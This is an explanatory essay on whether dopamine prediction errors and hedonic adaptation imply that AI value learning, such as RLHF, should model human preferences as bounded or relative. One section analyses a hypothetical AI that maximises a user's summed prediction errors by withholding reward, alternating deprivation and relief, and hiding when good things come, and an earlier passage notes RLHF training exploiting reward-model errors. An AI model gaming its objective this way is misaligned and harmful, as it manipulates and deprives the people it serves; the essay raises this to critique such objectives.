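# What reward prediction error and hedonic adaptation imply for learning human values

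## What value learning assumes about people

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get machines to use people's choices, ratings or other behaviour to work out what they want, and then act on it. The field exists because human wants are very hard to write down as rules. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the example of a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family pet is highly nutritious but has no understanding of what the family feels for it. Researchers usually have the machine infer the goal from people instead of trying to list every such exception.

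That inference needs some model of what a preference is. In the usual model, which comes from economics, every outcome has a number and people tend to pick the outcome with the higher number. Findings from neuroscience and psychology seem to clash with this. Brain cells that release dopamine respond to reward relative to what the animal expected. Other cells rescale their responses to the rewards on offer and level off at the top of their range. People partly get used to good and bad fortune. Some conclude that an AI should model human preferences as limited in size, as relative, or as dependent on a moving reference point. Whether any of that follows depends partly on what "reward" and "value" mean, because neuroscientists, economists and AI researchers use these words for different things.

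### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic pipeline of three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then mark which of two answers from the model they prefer, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the developers train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score well.

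The last step usually discourages the language model from changing too much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a version in which the model maximises its average score minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the original model. Without the penalty, training tends to find degenerate answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

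To get from "A is better than B" to a score, developers normally assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A. A lead of 1 for A gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. If annotators prefer A to B 73 times in 100, the fitted gap will be near 1. Economists have long used the same formula as the logit model of choice.

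These scores have no built-in ceiling or floor. Only the gaps between them count, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly calls the reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

The formula rests on a more general model of how people choose, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as noisy rationality. In this model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. With two certain outcomes, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with each score equal to β times the utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the model assumes preferences stay the same over time, do not depend on context, and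 rank any two outcomes. Lambert similarly observes, from the engineering side, that reinforcement learning assumes the same situation and action earn the same reward every time, while human preferences drift.

Giving each outcome one fixed score is convenient, but researchers have built alternatives. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each outcome a separate score for each of several values, then combines the scores according to how much each value matters to the person. Using several scores does not by itself bound them or make them change with what the person expects.

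### What utility measures

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much more someone prefers one outcome to another. Suppose Ana would rather visit Rome than Paris, and rather visit Paris than stay at home. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 fit that ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that in 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey saw a way to learn more from what people choose when they are uncertain of the result. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

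The method assigns home a utility of 0 and Rome a utility of 1. Ana then chooses between Paris for certain and a gamble that sends her to Rome with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home, with p increasing until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.7, Paris has a utility of 0.7. If her choices are consistent enough, there is a set of utilities for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

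The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 50 and adding 20 changes the expected utility of every gamble in the same way, so the gambles stay in the same order. *Decision Theory* states the general result that utility is unique once someone has fixed a zero and a unit. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures using different zeros and units. Assigning zero utility to staying at home therefore tells us nothing about Ana, but the ratio between two differences in utility does. For her, the difference between home and Paris is seven-thirds as large as the difference between Paris and Rome.

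Like Ana's utilities, Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But their unit matters, because doubling the scores would predict more consistent choices, whereas doubling Ana's utilities would not change the predictions.

Utility in this sense doesn't measure pleasure either. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned against confusing it with the older idea of utility in situations without risk. A utility of 0.7 doesn't mean that Ana feels 0.7 units of pleasure, or that she thinks of herself as maximising anything. This already complicates a quick comparison with the brain, because a nerve cell has a resting firing rate as well as a top rate, and utility has no counterpart to the resting rate.

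### Reward, prediction error, learned value and preference

Lambert complains that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of AI alignment, often in the same paper. "Reward" is just as ambiguous, so four quantities need separate names.

The *reward signal* is the number that arrives at a given moment, for instance on eating. *Learned value* is a stored estimate of the reward still to come from the present situation. The *reward prediction error* is the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, writes it in the standard form:

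δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

In this formula, r is the reward, V is the learned value, and γ is a discount factor, usually just under 1, applied to later rewards. A positive error raises the learned value and a negative one lowers it. The last concept is *preference*, the person's disposition to choose one outcome over another, which a utility function represents.

A diner who expects a lunch worth 4 and gets one worth 8, with no later reward to count, has a prediction error of 8 − 4 = 4. If the diner corrects half of each error, learned value rises to 6, then 7, then 7.5 over three visits, and the errors are 4, 2 and 1. After a dozen lunches the error is almost zero because the diner has learned what to expect. The reward is still 8 each time, learned value is higher than ever, and the diner may well prefer this café to its neighbour as strongly as before. A prediction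 error that fades to almost zero is therefore not evidence that lunch has lost its worth.

Learned value can also differ from preference. In Zhu's model, V tracks the rewards people go on to collect given how they actually behave, including their mistakes. Zhu uses a separate symbol, U, for what makes a person better off, and the mathematics doesn't require U and V to agree.

RLHF adds another confusion because the reward model's score has two roles. Developers fit it to human preferences, then use it as the reward signal for the language model. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes a training signal, which shapes the network that receives it, from a utility function, which expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Both differ from a dopamine response in an annotator's brain.

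### Bounded, relative and reference-dependent

The corrections to the usual model are often proposed together, but they are separate claims. Let x ≥ 0 be the amount of some good.

A *bounded* utility function has a finite maximum and minimum, or at least finite limits, over all possible outcomes. An example is U(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 towards 1 without reaching it. The function has no reference point, so three units score 0.95 whatever the person had yesterday.

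*Diminishing marginal utility*, where each further unit adds less, does not imply that utility is bounded, though many people confuse the two. With U(x) = ln(1 + x), the first unit adds 0.69, the tenth adds 0.10 and the hundredth adds 0.01, yet the total exceeds any given level if x is large enough. Bounded utility does require the gains to shrink eventually.

The difference appears when someone chooses between one unit for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous prize. Under 1 − e^(−x), the certain unit has a utility of 0.63, and the gamble's expected utility can never exceed 0.001, however large the prize. Under ln(1 + x), the person prefers the gamble once the prize exceeds 2^1000 − 1 units, a number of about 300 digits. An AI that reasoned about very large stakes would therefore treat the two people differently.

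A *reference-dependent* preference depends on gains and losses relative to some point r, such as an expectation or the status quo. Prospect theory, the account of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, uses functions of this kind. A simplified example scores an outcome x as v(x − r), which is the square root of a gain or minus twice the square root of a loss. An outcome of 100 then scores 10 for a person who started from 0, 0 for one who started from 100, and −10 for one who started from 125. These scores have no ceiling either, since square roots grow without limit.

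| Function | Ceiling? | Does each unit add less? | Reference point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | Yes | Yes | No |
| ln(1 + x) | No | Yes | No |
| v(x − r) | No | Only above r | Yes |
| tanh(x − r) | Yes | Only above r | Yes |

The last row, an S-shaped curve centred on r, shows that a function can have both a ceiling and a reference point. Shifting or stretching the utility scale does not create or remove any of these properties, so each is a real claim about the person.

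*Relative value* means value scored against the other options, whether present now or encountered recently. One version is (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). Ten units score 1 when the alternatives are 0 and 5, and 0.1 when the alternatives are 0 and 100, even if what the person owns or expects stays the same. Because these scores always lie between 0 and 1, they can be mistaken for bounded utility. But a score of 1 only marks the best option available, and adding a better one would lower that score. Within a single set of options, this formula only shifts and rescales the values, which does not by itself change any choice.

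### From a brain signal to a goal for an AI

The idea of taking human values from the brain's reward system is at least a decade old. Sarma and Hay suggested that an AI could start from the emotional systems that all mammals share and refine its model of human values by watching people. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) lists those systems as play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) identified human values with concepts that encode the brain's learned values. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* asked whether people's innate reward functions would make a good target. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and neural recordings, but not copying them exactly.

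More recent proposals draw more directly on the signals themselves. *Subjective functions* (2025) starts from hedonic adaptation and momentary well-being and proposes that prediction errors are themselves subjectively valuable. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes recording annotators' brain activity while they judge a model's answers, and using activity from valuation regions as a direct expression of preference alongside their ratings. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, offers this as a framework and reports no experiment.

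All these proposals have to get from a signal to a goal through five stages: how the brain codes the signal, what value the person learns from it, what the person chooses, what the person prefers, and what an AI should serve. Any step from one stage to the next can fail.

Zhu treats a dopamine measurement as f(δ) plus noise, where δ is the prediction error and f is how the nerve cell encodes it. If f is a straight line, researchers can recover the relative sizes of the errors from the measurements. If they know only that f rises, they can recover the order of the errors but not their relative sizes. A response that flattens at the top might therefore come from f rather than from the errors, just as a bathroom scale may stop at 150 kilograms when the person on it weighs more.

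Zhu's model also separates learning from choice, with one component that stores learned value and another that selects actions. The same prediction error trains both, but they hold different numbers. People can also choose against their preferences when a cue or a craving takes over. Zhu represents this as a weighted mix of long-run and short-run utility. The weight on long-run utility can drop briefly, as when a smoker who wants to quit sees a packet of cigarettes.

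Brain data can help with these middle stages. Two models of a person may predict the same choices but different neural signals, and a recording could then show which one fits better. But deciding what an AI should serve requires a standard for what makes someone better off, and Zhu argues that no measurement can determine that standard. The same applies to the score inside a reward model. It is a quantity in a trained network, and a developer who treats it as the user's good has to defend that choice separately.

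## Dopamine prediction errors and the values they train

Dopamine neurons respond to reward compared with what the animal expected, but a learner can use comparisons to arrive at values that are not themselves comparisons. A shopkeeper with a pair of scales sees only which side is heavier, yet can find the weight of a parcel by adding known weights to the other pan until the two sides balance. People who conclude that preferences are relative often start from the dopamine response, but that response doesn't by itself show that what the animal values is a comparison.

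### How errors build a learned value

The standard account of dopamine rests on temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, as Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) recount in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. At each step from a situation s to the next situation s′, the learner uses the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), to correct its stored estimate:

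V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α is the share of each error that the learner corrects. Suppose a light always comes just before a drop of juice worth 10, nothing of value follows the juice, and α is 0.5. The learner starts by expecting nothing, and each error is half the one before, as with the diner's lunches. Suppose also that a tone always comes before a larger drop, worth 20.

| Trial | Error after light | Value of light | Error after tone | Value of tone |
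|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.375 | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 20 | about 0 | about 10 | about 0 | about 20 |

By trial 20 both errors have vanished, and someone who recorded only the response to juice would see no difference between the small drop and the large one. But the stored values are still 10 and 20, so a learner that picks the cue with the higher stored value will pick the tone every time.

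Suppose both drops then change to 15. The same juice now produces an error of +5 after the light and −5 after the tone, because the error is relative to expectation. The values of both cues still settle at 15, because learning stops once V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′), which does not depend on what the learner used to expect.

The error signal also still differs between the cues, but earlier, when each cue appears. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, the learner expects little reward just before it. When the light appears, expected reward jumps from about 0 to about 10 (with γ close to 1), producing a prediction error of about 10. The tone produces an error of about 20.

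This arithmetic doesn't prove that anyone's values are absolute, because V takes on the properties of r. If the brain has already scored the juice against other drinks, or capped its worth, the learned value will also be relative or capped, but because of that earlier step rather than because the expectation was subtracted.

### Recordings from monkeys and mice

The theory came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Schultz and colleagues describe a task in which a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst just after the light instead and did not respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate just when the juice would have arrived, more than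 a second after the light. No stimulus occurred at that moment, so the dip is hard to explain without an expectation of when the juice would come.

These responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons and were similar for juice and a piece of apple. The burst, the lack of change in firing and the dip match a positive, zero and negative δ. To reproduce the timing of the dip, Schultz and colleagues gave each moment after the cue its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over such a delay, and much of the later dispute concerns this part of the model.

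For decades the evidence showed that dopamine activity resembled a TD error, but not what computed it. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit in mice. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. One odour was usually followed by stimulation and another never was. Over training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the first odour, and their activity dipped when the stimulation failed to come. D1 neurons, accumbens cells that carry one type of dopamine receptor, responded more and more strongly to the same odour, as expected if they encode its learned value.

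The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven different patterns. Dopamine activity rose when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped. During steady stimulation it stayed slightly below baseline, which is what the TD formula gives when γ is less than 1. In effect, the dopamine neurons were subtracting recent D1 activity from current D1 activity. A model with one such subtraction accounted for about 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it, and more complicated models did no better. The estimated γ was about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second later would count for roughly half as much.

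This is the best evidence so far that a brain circuit performs the TD subtraction, but the learned responses in the odour task were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, does not claim that all reward learning runs on TD errors or even on dopamine. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. That value is the r in the formula, the most important term for anyone hoping to read human values from the brain.

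### Rival accounts of the same signal

The best-developed rival is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), which Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) set out in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In this model, when a reward arrives, the animal looks back at what came before it, and dopamine marks events that seem to cause something important. Suppose a bell precedes every reward, but only one bell in ten leads to a reward. The backward association, from reward to bell, is 100%, while the forward prediction, from bell to reward, is 10%. In ANCCR, the animal stores the backward figure and calculates the forward one with Bayes' rule, multiplying by the ratio of rewards to bells.

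Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories against each other in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Thirsty mice learned that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then also got extra water without warning, while others got the same amount of extra water signalled by a new odour. Standard measures of how well odour A predicts water, forward or backward, changed equally for both groups. Yet the mice with unsignalled water licked less in anticipation after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell steadily. The mice with signalled water kept up their licking, and their dopamine response fell much less.

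TD learning can explain the difference. The response to odour A is the jump from the value of waiting to the value of having smelled A. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the jump shrinks. But the explanation works only if the model describes the waiting period suitably. A version with no representation of the time between trials predicted no change, and one with perfect timing predicted that the response would fall in both sets of mice. To partly address the worry that they had picked a convenient description, Qian and colleagues trained neural networks with TD learning, and the networks developed a similar description without being given it.

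Their result also shows that dopamine can be a misleading measure of value. Odour A led to the same water with the same probability throughout. Someone who used the dopamine response to A to gauge how much the mouse valued that water would have concluded that the water's value had dropped, even though only the alternative had changed.

The ANCCR group has since produced evidence that TD learning has trouble explaining. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each led to sucrose half the time, then stopped rewarding tone A until the mice no longer responded to it. When the rewards came back, mice that had heard only unrewarded A in the meantime recovered within a few trials. Mice that had also kept getting sucrose after tone B relearned A as slowly as they had learned it the first time, and 40% never relearned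 it. Suppressing dopamine when the B rewards arrived protected the memory of A. A simple TD learner struggles to explain either the fast recovery or the erasure, because it would lose the value of A as soon as A went unrewarded, and rewards after B would not affect A. Some more elaborate prediction-error models can explain the difference between the two groups, but the researchers found the same erasure when the B rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A, which those models did not predict.

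Learning speed is another difficulty for TD models. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave some mice a tone and sucrose about once a minute and others about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. TD models usually let the modeller choose α, and they don't predict this relationship between reward spacing and learning speed. A different α would change how quickly the values in the light-and-tone example reach 10 and 20, but not their final levels.

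The error at the reward does not always fade, either. Qian and colleagues saw the dopamine response to water decline as mice learned. But in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, responses to reward did not fall significantly over about 800 trials, even as responses to the cue grew.

Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) reject the theory outright in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*. The mice had their heads fixed, but they still pushed and strained. The researchers used force sensors and found dopamine neurons tuned to forward or backward force, whether or not the mouse was learning. Variations in force and licking accounted for the activity that others attribute to prediction errors, including the effects of reward size, probability and omission. Manipulating the neurons changed how the mice moved but not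 what they learned.

The correlation with force is weaker evidence than it looks, because movement follows prediction errors. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) had people reach for targets with different chances of reward. After feedback, the participants' hands briefly sped up or slowed down in proportion to the prediction error. If errors change movement, force will correlate with dopamine even when dopamine encodes the error. The failure to change learning is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with other experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons did produce learning in animals.

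They may learn something other than a single value, however. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model free prediction errors*, rats received dopamine stimulation while learning which events followed which. They learned to link cues to particular later events, but the cues did not become valuable themselves. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, found that the mouse striatum encodes how widely rewards vary as well as their average. Such a code can distinguish a certain reward of 10 from an even chance of 0 or 20, although both have the same mean. D1 neurons mainly encoded the high end of the range, and D2 neurons the low end. Removing the dopamine input disorganised this code but left the coding of average value intact, which would be surprising if dopamine's main function were to maintain that average.

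TD learning remains the leading explanation of fast dopamine responses, but it's probably incomplete. The dispute doesn't strengthen the case that preferences are relative. If the TD account is right, an error measured relative to expectation can still train values that are not relative. If dopamine mainly adjusts movement, as Bakhurin and colleagues think, the signal is even weaker evidence of what an animal prefers.

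### Schultz's argument for ever better rewards

Wolfram Schultz, who made the monkey recordings, argues in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) that animals and people try to obtain positive prediction errors, and that this drives them towards better and better rewards. People who see dopamine as evidence of bounded wants have drawn almost the opposite conclusion.

He argues that reward learning runs in a loop. A reward that beats expectation produces a positive error, which raises the expectation. The same reward then produces a smaller error, so the agent needs a better reward to get another error as large as the last. The loop stops only when the agent can find nothing better. A disappointment lowers the expectation, which makes the next positive error easier to get and starts the loop again.

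With a learning rate of α = 0.5, a reward has to rise by 1 each time to keep producing an error of 2. Schultz contrasts this loop with systems that correct errors around a fixed set point, as a thermostat does. In reinforcement learning, the expectation moves and can grow "without predetermined bounds". He thinks this helps explain greed, overconsumption and the restlessness of people who get what they wanted and soon want more.

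This is not evidence that utility is unbounded, because an expectation without a set point can still approach a limit if the rewards do. Someone with the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−x) always prefers more and could pursue it forever. Each improvement would produce a positive prediction error, but the errors would have to shrink because utility is bounded.

The unbounded function ln(1 + x) can produce the same pursuit of more as a bounded function. We therefore can't use restlessness, or a dopamine response that fades with familiarity, to tell whether wants are bounded.

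### Do animals seek the error itself?

Schultz's loop works only if agents seek the error itself as well as the reward that causes it. His main evidence is self-stimulation, in which rats, mice and monkeys repeat actions that excite their own dopamine neurons. The mice in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, for example, quickly learned to press a lever for five seconds of stimulation at 50 pulses a second, and showed no sign of satiation.

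An animal that cares only about learned value would also keep pressing a lever that stimulates its dopamine neurons. A natural prediction error shrinks as the animal learns to expect the reward, but a laser can excite the neurons however much stimulation the animal expects. If each press delivers an artificial error of 10 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the learned value of the lever goes from 5 to 10 to 15 and keeps climbing. The animal then presses because it greatly overestimates the lever's value, even if it doesn't want errors themselves.

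An experimenter could separate the two explanations by offering an animal a choice between a safe reward of 20 that it fully expects and a gamble between 0 and 10. The safe reward produces no prediction error when it arrives, whereas the gamble produces a positive one about half the time. An agent that sought positive errors at the moment of reward would take the gamble, even though it would receive 15 fewer units of reward on average.

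Schultz raises this problem himself. He accepts that an animal might go for the small risky reward for a while, but expects the larger safe one to win because its higher prediction makes its cue produce a larger dopamine response. He is probably right, but the cue response is larger because the learned value is larger, so learned value now explains what the pursuit of errors was supposed to explain. He also admits that he would always go for a good piece of chocolate simply because he likes it, even when it is no better than he expected. His own theory predicts no dopamine response to that chocolate when it arrives on schedule.

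Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested the premise more directly in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*. Dopamine neurons typically fire at 10 to 20 impulses a second for less than a second during a natural prediction error. Most self-stimulation studies drive them much faster. The researchers let rats press one lever for sucrose and another for one second of stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Six rats received 20 pulses a second, and another five received 50.

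When one press was enough, the rats worked for stimulation at either rate. The researchers then required an average of five presses, and later ten. Rats on the slower, more natural stimulation largely stopped pressing for it but still worked for sucrose. Rats on the faster stimulation kept pressing hard for both. A sound that had come before sucrose made the rats press for sucrose, but a sound that had come before the slower stimulation didn't make them press for that stimulation.

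The slower stimulation was still strong enough to affect learning. In a separate experiment, nine rats already knew that a light predicted food. The researchers then added a sound that gave no new information, which rats normally ignore. When the food arrived together with stimulation at 20 pulses a second, the rats learned about the sound. So stimulation at a natural rate could produce learning, even though the rats would hardly work for it. Weixing Pan similarly found that stimulating dopamine neurons when a reward arrived could reinforce reward-seeking, but using the stimulation in place of a cue did not trigger reward-seeking.

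The question remains open because the groups in the Millard study were small and mice do adjust their choices to get dopamine stimulation. Schultz notes that nobody has tested dopamine self-stimulation in humans. Still, the most natural reading of these experiments is that animals pursue rewards and learn from errors, and that an abnormally strong signal, such as a 50-pulse laser, can make them press a lever to get it.

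### Adding up a person's prediction errors

The distinction matters a great deal for an AI that tries to serve someone. *Subjective functions* proposed treating prediction errors as valuable in themselves. Suppose an AI did this in the crudest way, by trying to maximise the sum of a user's errors. In the simple case with no future-value term, the error on day t is the reward minus the current expectation, δ_t = r_t − V_t, and the update is V_(t+1) = V_t + αδ_t. Rearranging gives

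δ_t = (V_(t+1) − V_t) / α

When we add these up from day 0 to day T − 1, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

Σδ = (V_T − V_0) / α

This holds in the light example, where the first four errors add up to 18.75, the final value of 9.375 divided by 0.5.

The sum depends only on the user's expectation at the start and at the end, so almost all the reward in between has no effect on it. If a user who begins by expecting nothing gets 10 every day, the errors add up to about 20, whether this lasts a month or fifty years. The AI would get a higher score by withholding all reward until shortly before the end and then giving a lot. The table compares three plans over 100 days, with α = 0.5 and an initial expectation of 0.

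| Plan | Total reward | Sum of all errors | Sum of positive errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every day | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing for 95 days, then 20 a day | 100 | 38.75 | 38.75 |
| 10 and 0 on alternate days | 500 | 6.7 | 338 |

An AI that maximised the sum of all errors would prefer the second plan to the first, even though the second delivers only a tenth of the reward.

Counting only the positive errors, on the theory that pleasant surprises are good and disappointments are just their absence, makes things worse. The steady plan still scores 20, but the alternating plan scores 338 and keeps scoring for as long as it runs. Each day without reward lowers the user's expectation, so the next day's 10 is a surprise again. After the first few rounds, the user gets a positive error of about 6.7 every second day. The AI can therefore raise its score by repeatedly depriving the user and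 then relieving them, even though the user receives only half the reward they could have had.

An AI can exploit even the sum of all errors in this way if the learning rate varies, as Burke and colleagues' findings suggest it does. Raising an expectation from 0 to 10 with α = 0.1 produces errors that add up to 100. Lowering it back to 0 with α = 0.5 produces errors that add up to −20. The user's expectation is then back where it started, but the AI has gained 80.

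An AI that counted positive errors would also have reason to conceal when good things will happen. Schultz points out that dopamine neurons respond to a reward of exactly the expected size if it comes at an unexpected moment, so the concealment would raise the count. Making good things harder to get might raise it further. *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* (Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami, 2019) reports that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a reward when the monkeys had just performed a more demanding action to get it.

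## Whether ceilings on signals and appetites mean bounded utility

Dopamine neurons can fire only so fast, and a thirsty animal eventually stops drinking. Some people conclude from facts like these that human utility is bounded. That conclusion requires a link between a neuron's response and the utility revealed by choices between gambles. This link has been measured well in two monkeys.

### Juice, gambles and dopamine

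In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz let the monkeys choose between a safe amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They assigned a utility of 0 to the smallest amount, 0.1 ml, and 1 to the largest, 1.2 ml. They offered a gamble between these two and adjusted the safe amount until the monkey no longer favoured either option. On one day this happened at 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. Gambles between 0.76 ml and each of the two extremes gave the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The researchers repeated this process to find up to nine points on the utility curve.

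The curve bent upwards for small amounts, ran roughly straight in the middle and flattened for large amounts. So the monkeys liked risk with small amounts but disliked it with larger ones. They valued a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml at more than its average of 0.25 ml, and a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml at less than its average of 1.05 ml. The curve also predicted the value they placed on 12 gambles that the researchers had not used to draw it.

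The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received three gambles without having to choose. The gambles were 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In each one, the larger amount was 0.15 ml above the average, so receiving it produced the same prediction error in millilitres. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the larger amount in the middle gamble as in the other two (effect sizes of 1.4 against 0.7 and 0.6). The middle gamble fell on the steepest part of the utility curve, where an extra 0.15 ml added the most utility.

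In a test with 37 more neurons, juice arrived at unpredictable moments in 12 sizes. The monkeys expected almost nothing just before each delivery, so the prediction error was the whole utility of the juice. The neurons' responses rose with the amount of juice, along much the same curve as the one derived from the monkeys' choices. The results were less clear when the monkeys received the smaller amount and were disappointed. Across all the neurons, the dip in firing did not track the utility lost, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and have about a fifth as much room to go down as up.

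These results suggest that the reward in the prediction-error formula is already subjective before the brain subtracts the expectation. If so, values learned from these errors will curve the same way as the monkey's utility function. Stauffer and colleagues checked this by feeding the recorded responses into a temporal-difference model. The model learned a higher value for a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml than for one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, and the monkeys also preferred the riskier one.

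The curve seems to flatten near 1.2 ml because of the larger amounts themselves, at least over the short run, and not only because 1.2 ml was the most on offer. When the researchers measured utility separately for amounts from 0 to 0.5 ml, only the upward bend appeared. If the monkeys had simply fitted the same S-shape to whatever range they faced, the whole curve would have appeared at a smaller scale. However, Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, found that such curves stretch and shift over months as the rewards on offer change.

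### Beyond the last measured drop

The monkeys' utility for juice flattened, but that doesn't mean it had a ceiling. The researchers arbitrarily assigned the top value of 1 to the largest amount. They describe the curves as "nonsaturating" within the range they tested, but this isn't strong evidence against a ceiling, because they had required the fitted curve never to fall, based on the usual assumption in economics that more of a good can't lower total utility.

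Suppose the curve has a height of 1 and a slope of 0.5 per ml at 1.2 ml, and let y be the number of millilitres beyond that. The curve could continue as 1 + 0.5(1 − e^(−y)), which never exceeds 1.5, or as 1 + 0.5 ln(1 + y), which has no ceiling. Both have the same height, slope and curvature at y = 0.

| Juice | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 ml | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.3 ml | 1.048 | 1.048 |
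| 2.2 ml | 1.316 | 1.347 |
| 11.2 ml | 1.500 | 2.199 |
| 1,001.2 ml | 1.500 | 4.454 |

An experimenter could tell these two curves apart by offering 11 ml, but another curve could match all the data up to 11 ml and level off later. Any set of choices over a limited range fits both a function with a ceiling beyond that range and one that keeps growing slowly. To infer a ceiling from the data, we need a further argument about how brains or preferences work.

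### From limited dopamine to limited utility

People who think human utility is bounded often argue from physiology. Dopamine and endorphins are part of how the brain represents how good things are, and their levels are limited, so the brain's nearest equivalent to a utility function must be limited too. They add that a finite brain is very unlikely to work with infinite quantities, and that a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values, would probably be enough to store any utility a person needs.

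The most direct reply is that a limited signal can record an unlimited quantity if it records changes. Moving to a better situation might raise dopamine for a while, and the person would still be better off after it returned to its usual level. On this view, a brief rise marks a lasting gain, just as a car's wheel sensor can record thousands of kilometres by producing the same small pulse at every turn.

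A ceiling on prediction errors can slow learning without limiting the value that is eventually learned. Suppose a learner's error signal can't exceed 10, the learner corrects half of each signaled error, and a cue always leads to a reward worth 1,000. Starting from zero, the learned value rises by 5 on each trial until it reaches 990 after 198 trials, then settles at 1,000.

This reply works less well when rewards are uncertain. Suppose the cue leads to 1,000 once in a hundred trials and otherwise to nothing, so the average reward is 10. The cap limits the error from a win to 10 instead of nearly 1,000, while each of the 99 losses lowers the learned value. These effects balance when the learned value is about 0.1, a hundredth of the true average. Raising the prize to a million would not change the learned value. A learner with a capped signal would therefore treat rare, enormous prizes much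 as someone with bounded utility does.

That is probably the best case for the physiological argument, but it concerns what an animal learns by trial and error. A person who hears the odds can work out that the cue is worth 10 on average and choose accordingly. The recordings from monkeys don't show a hard cap of this kind, since the largest reward was 1.2 ml.

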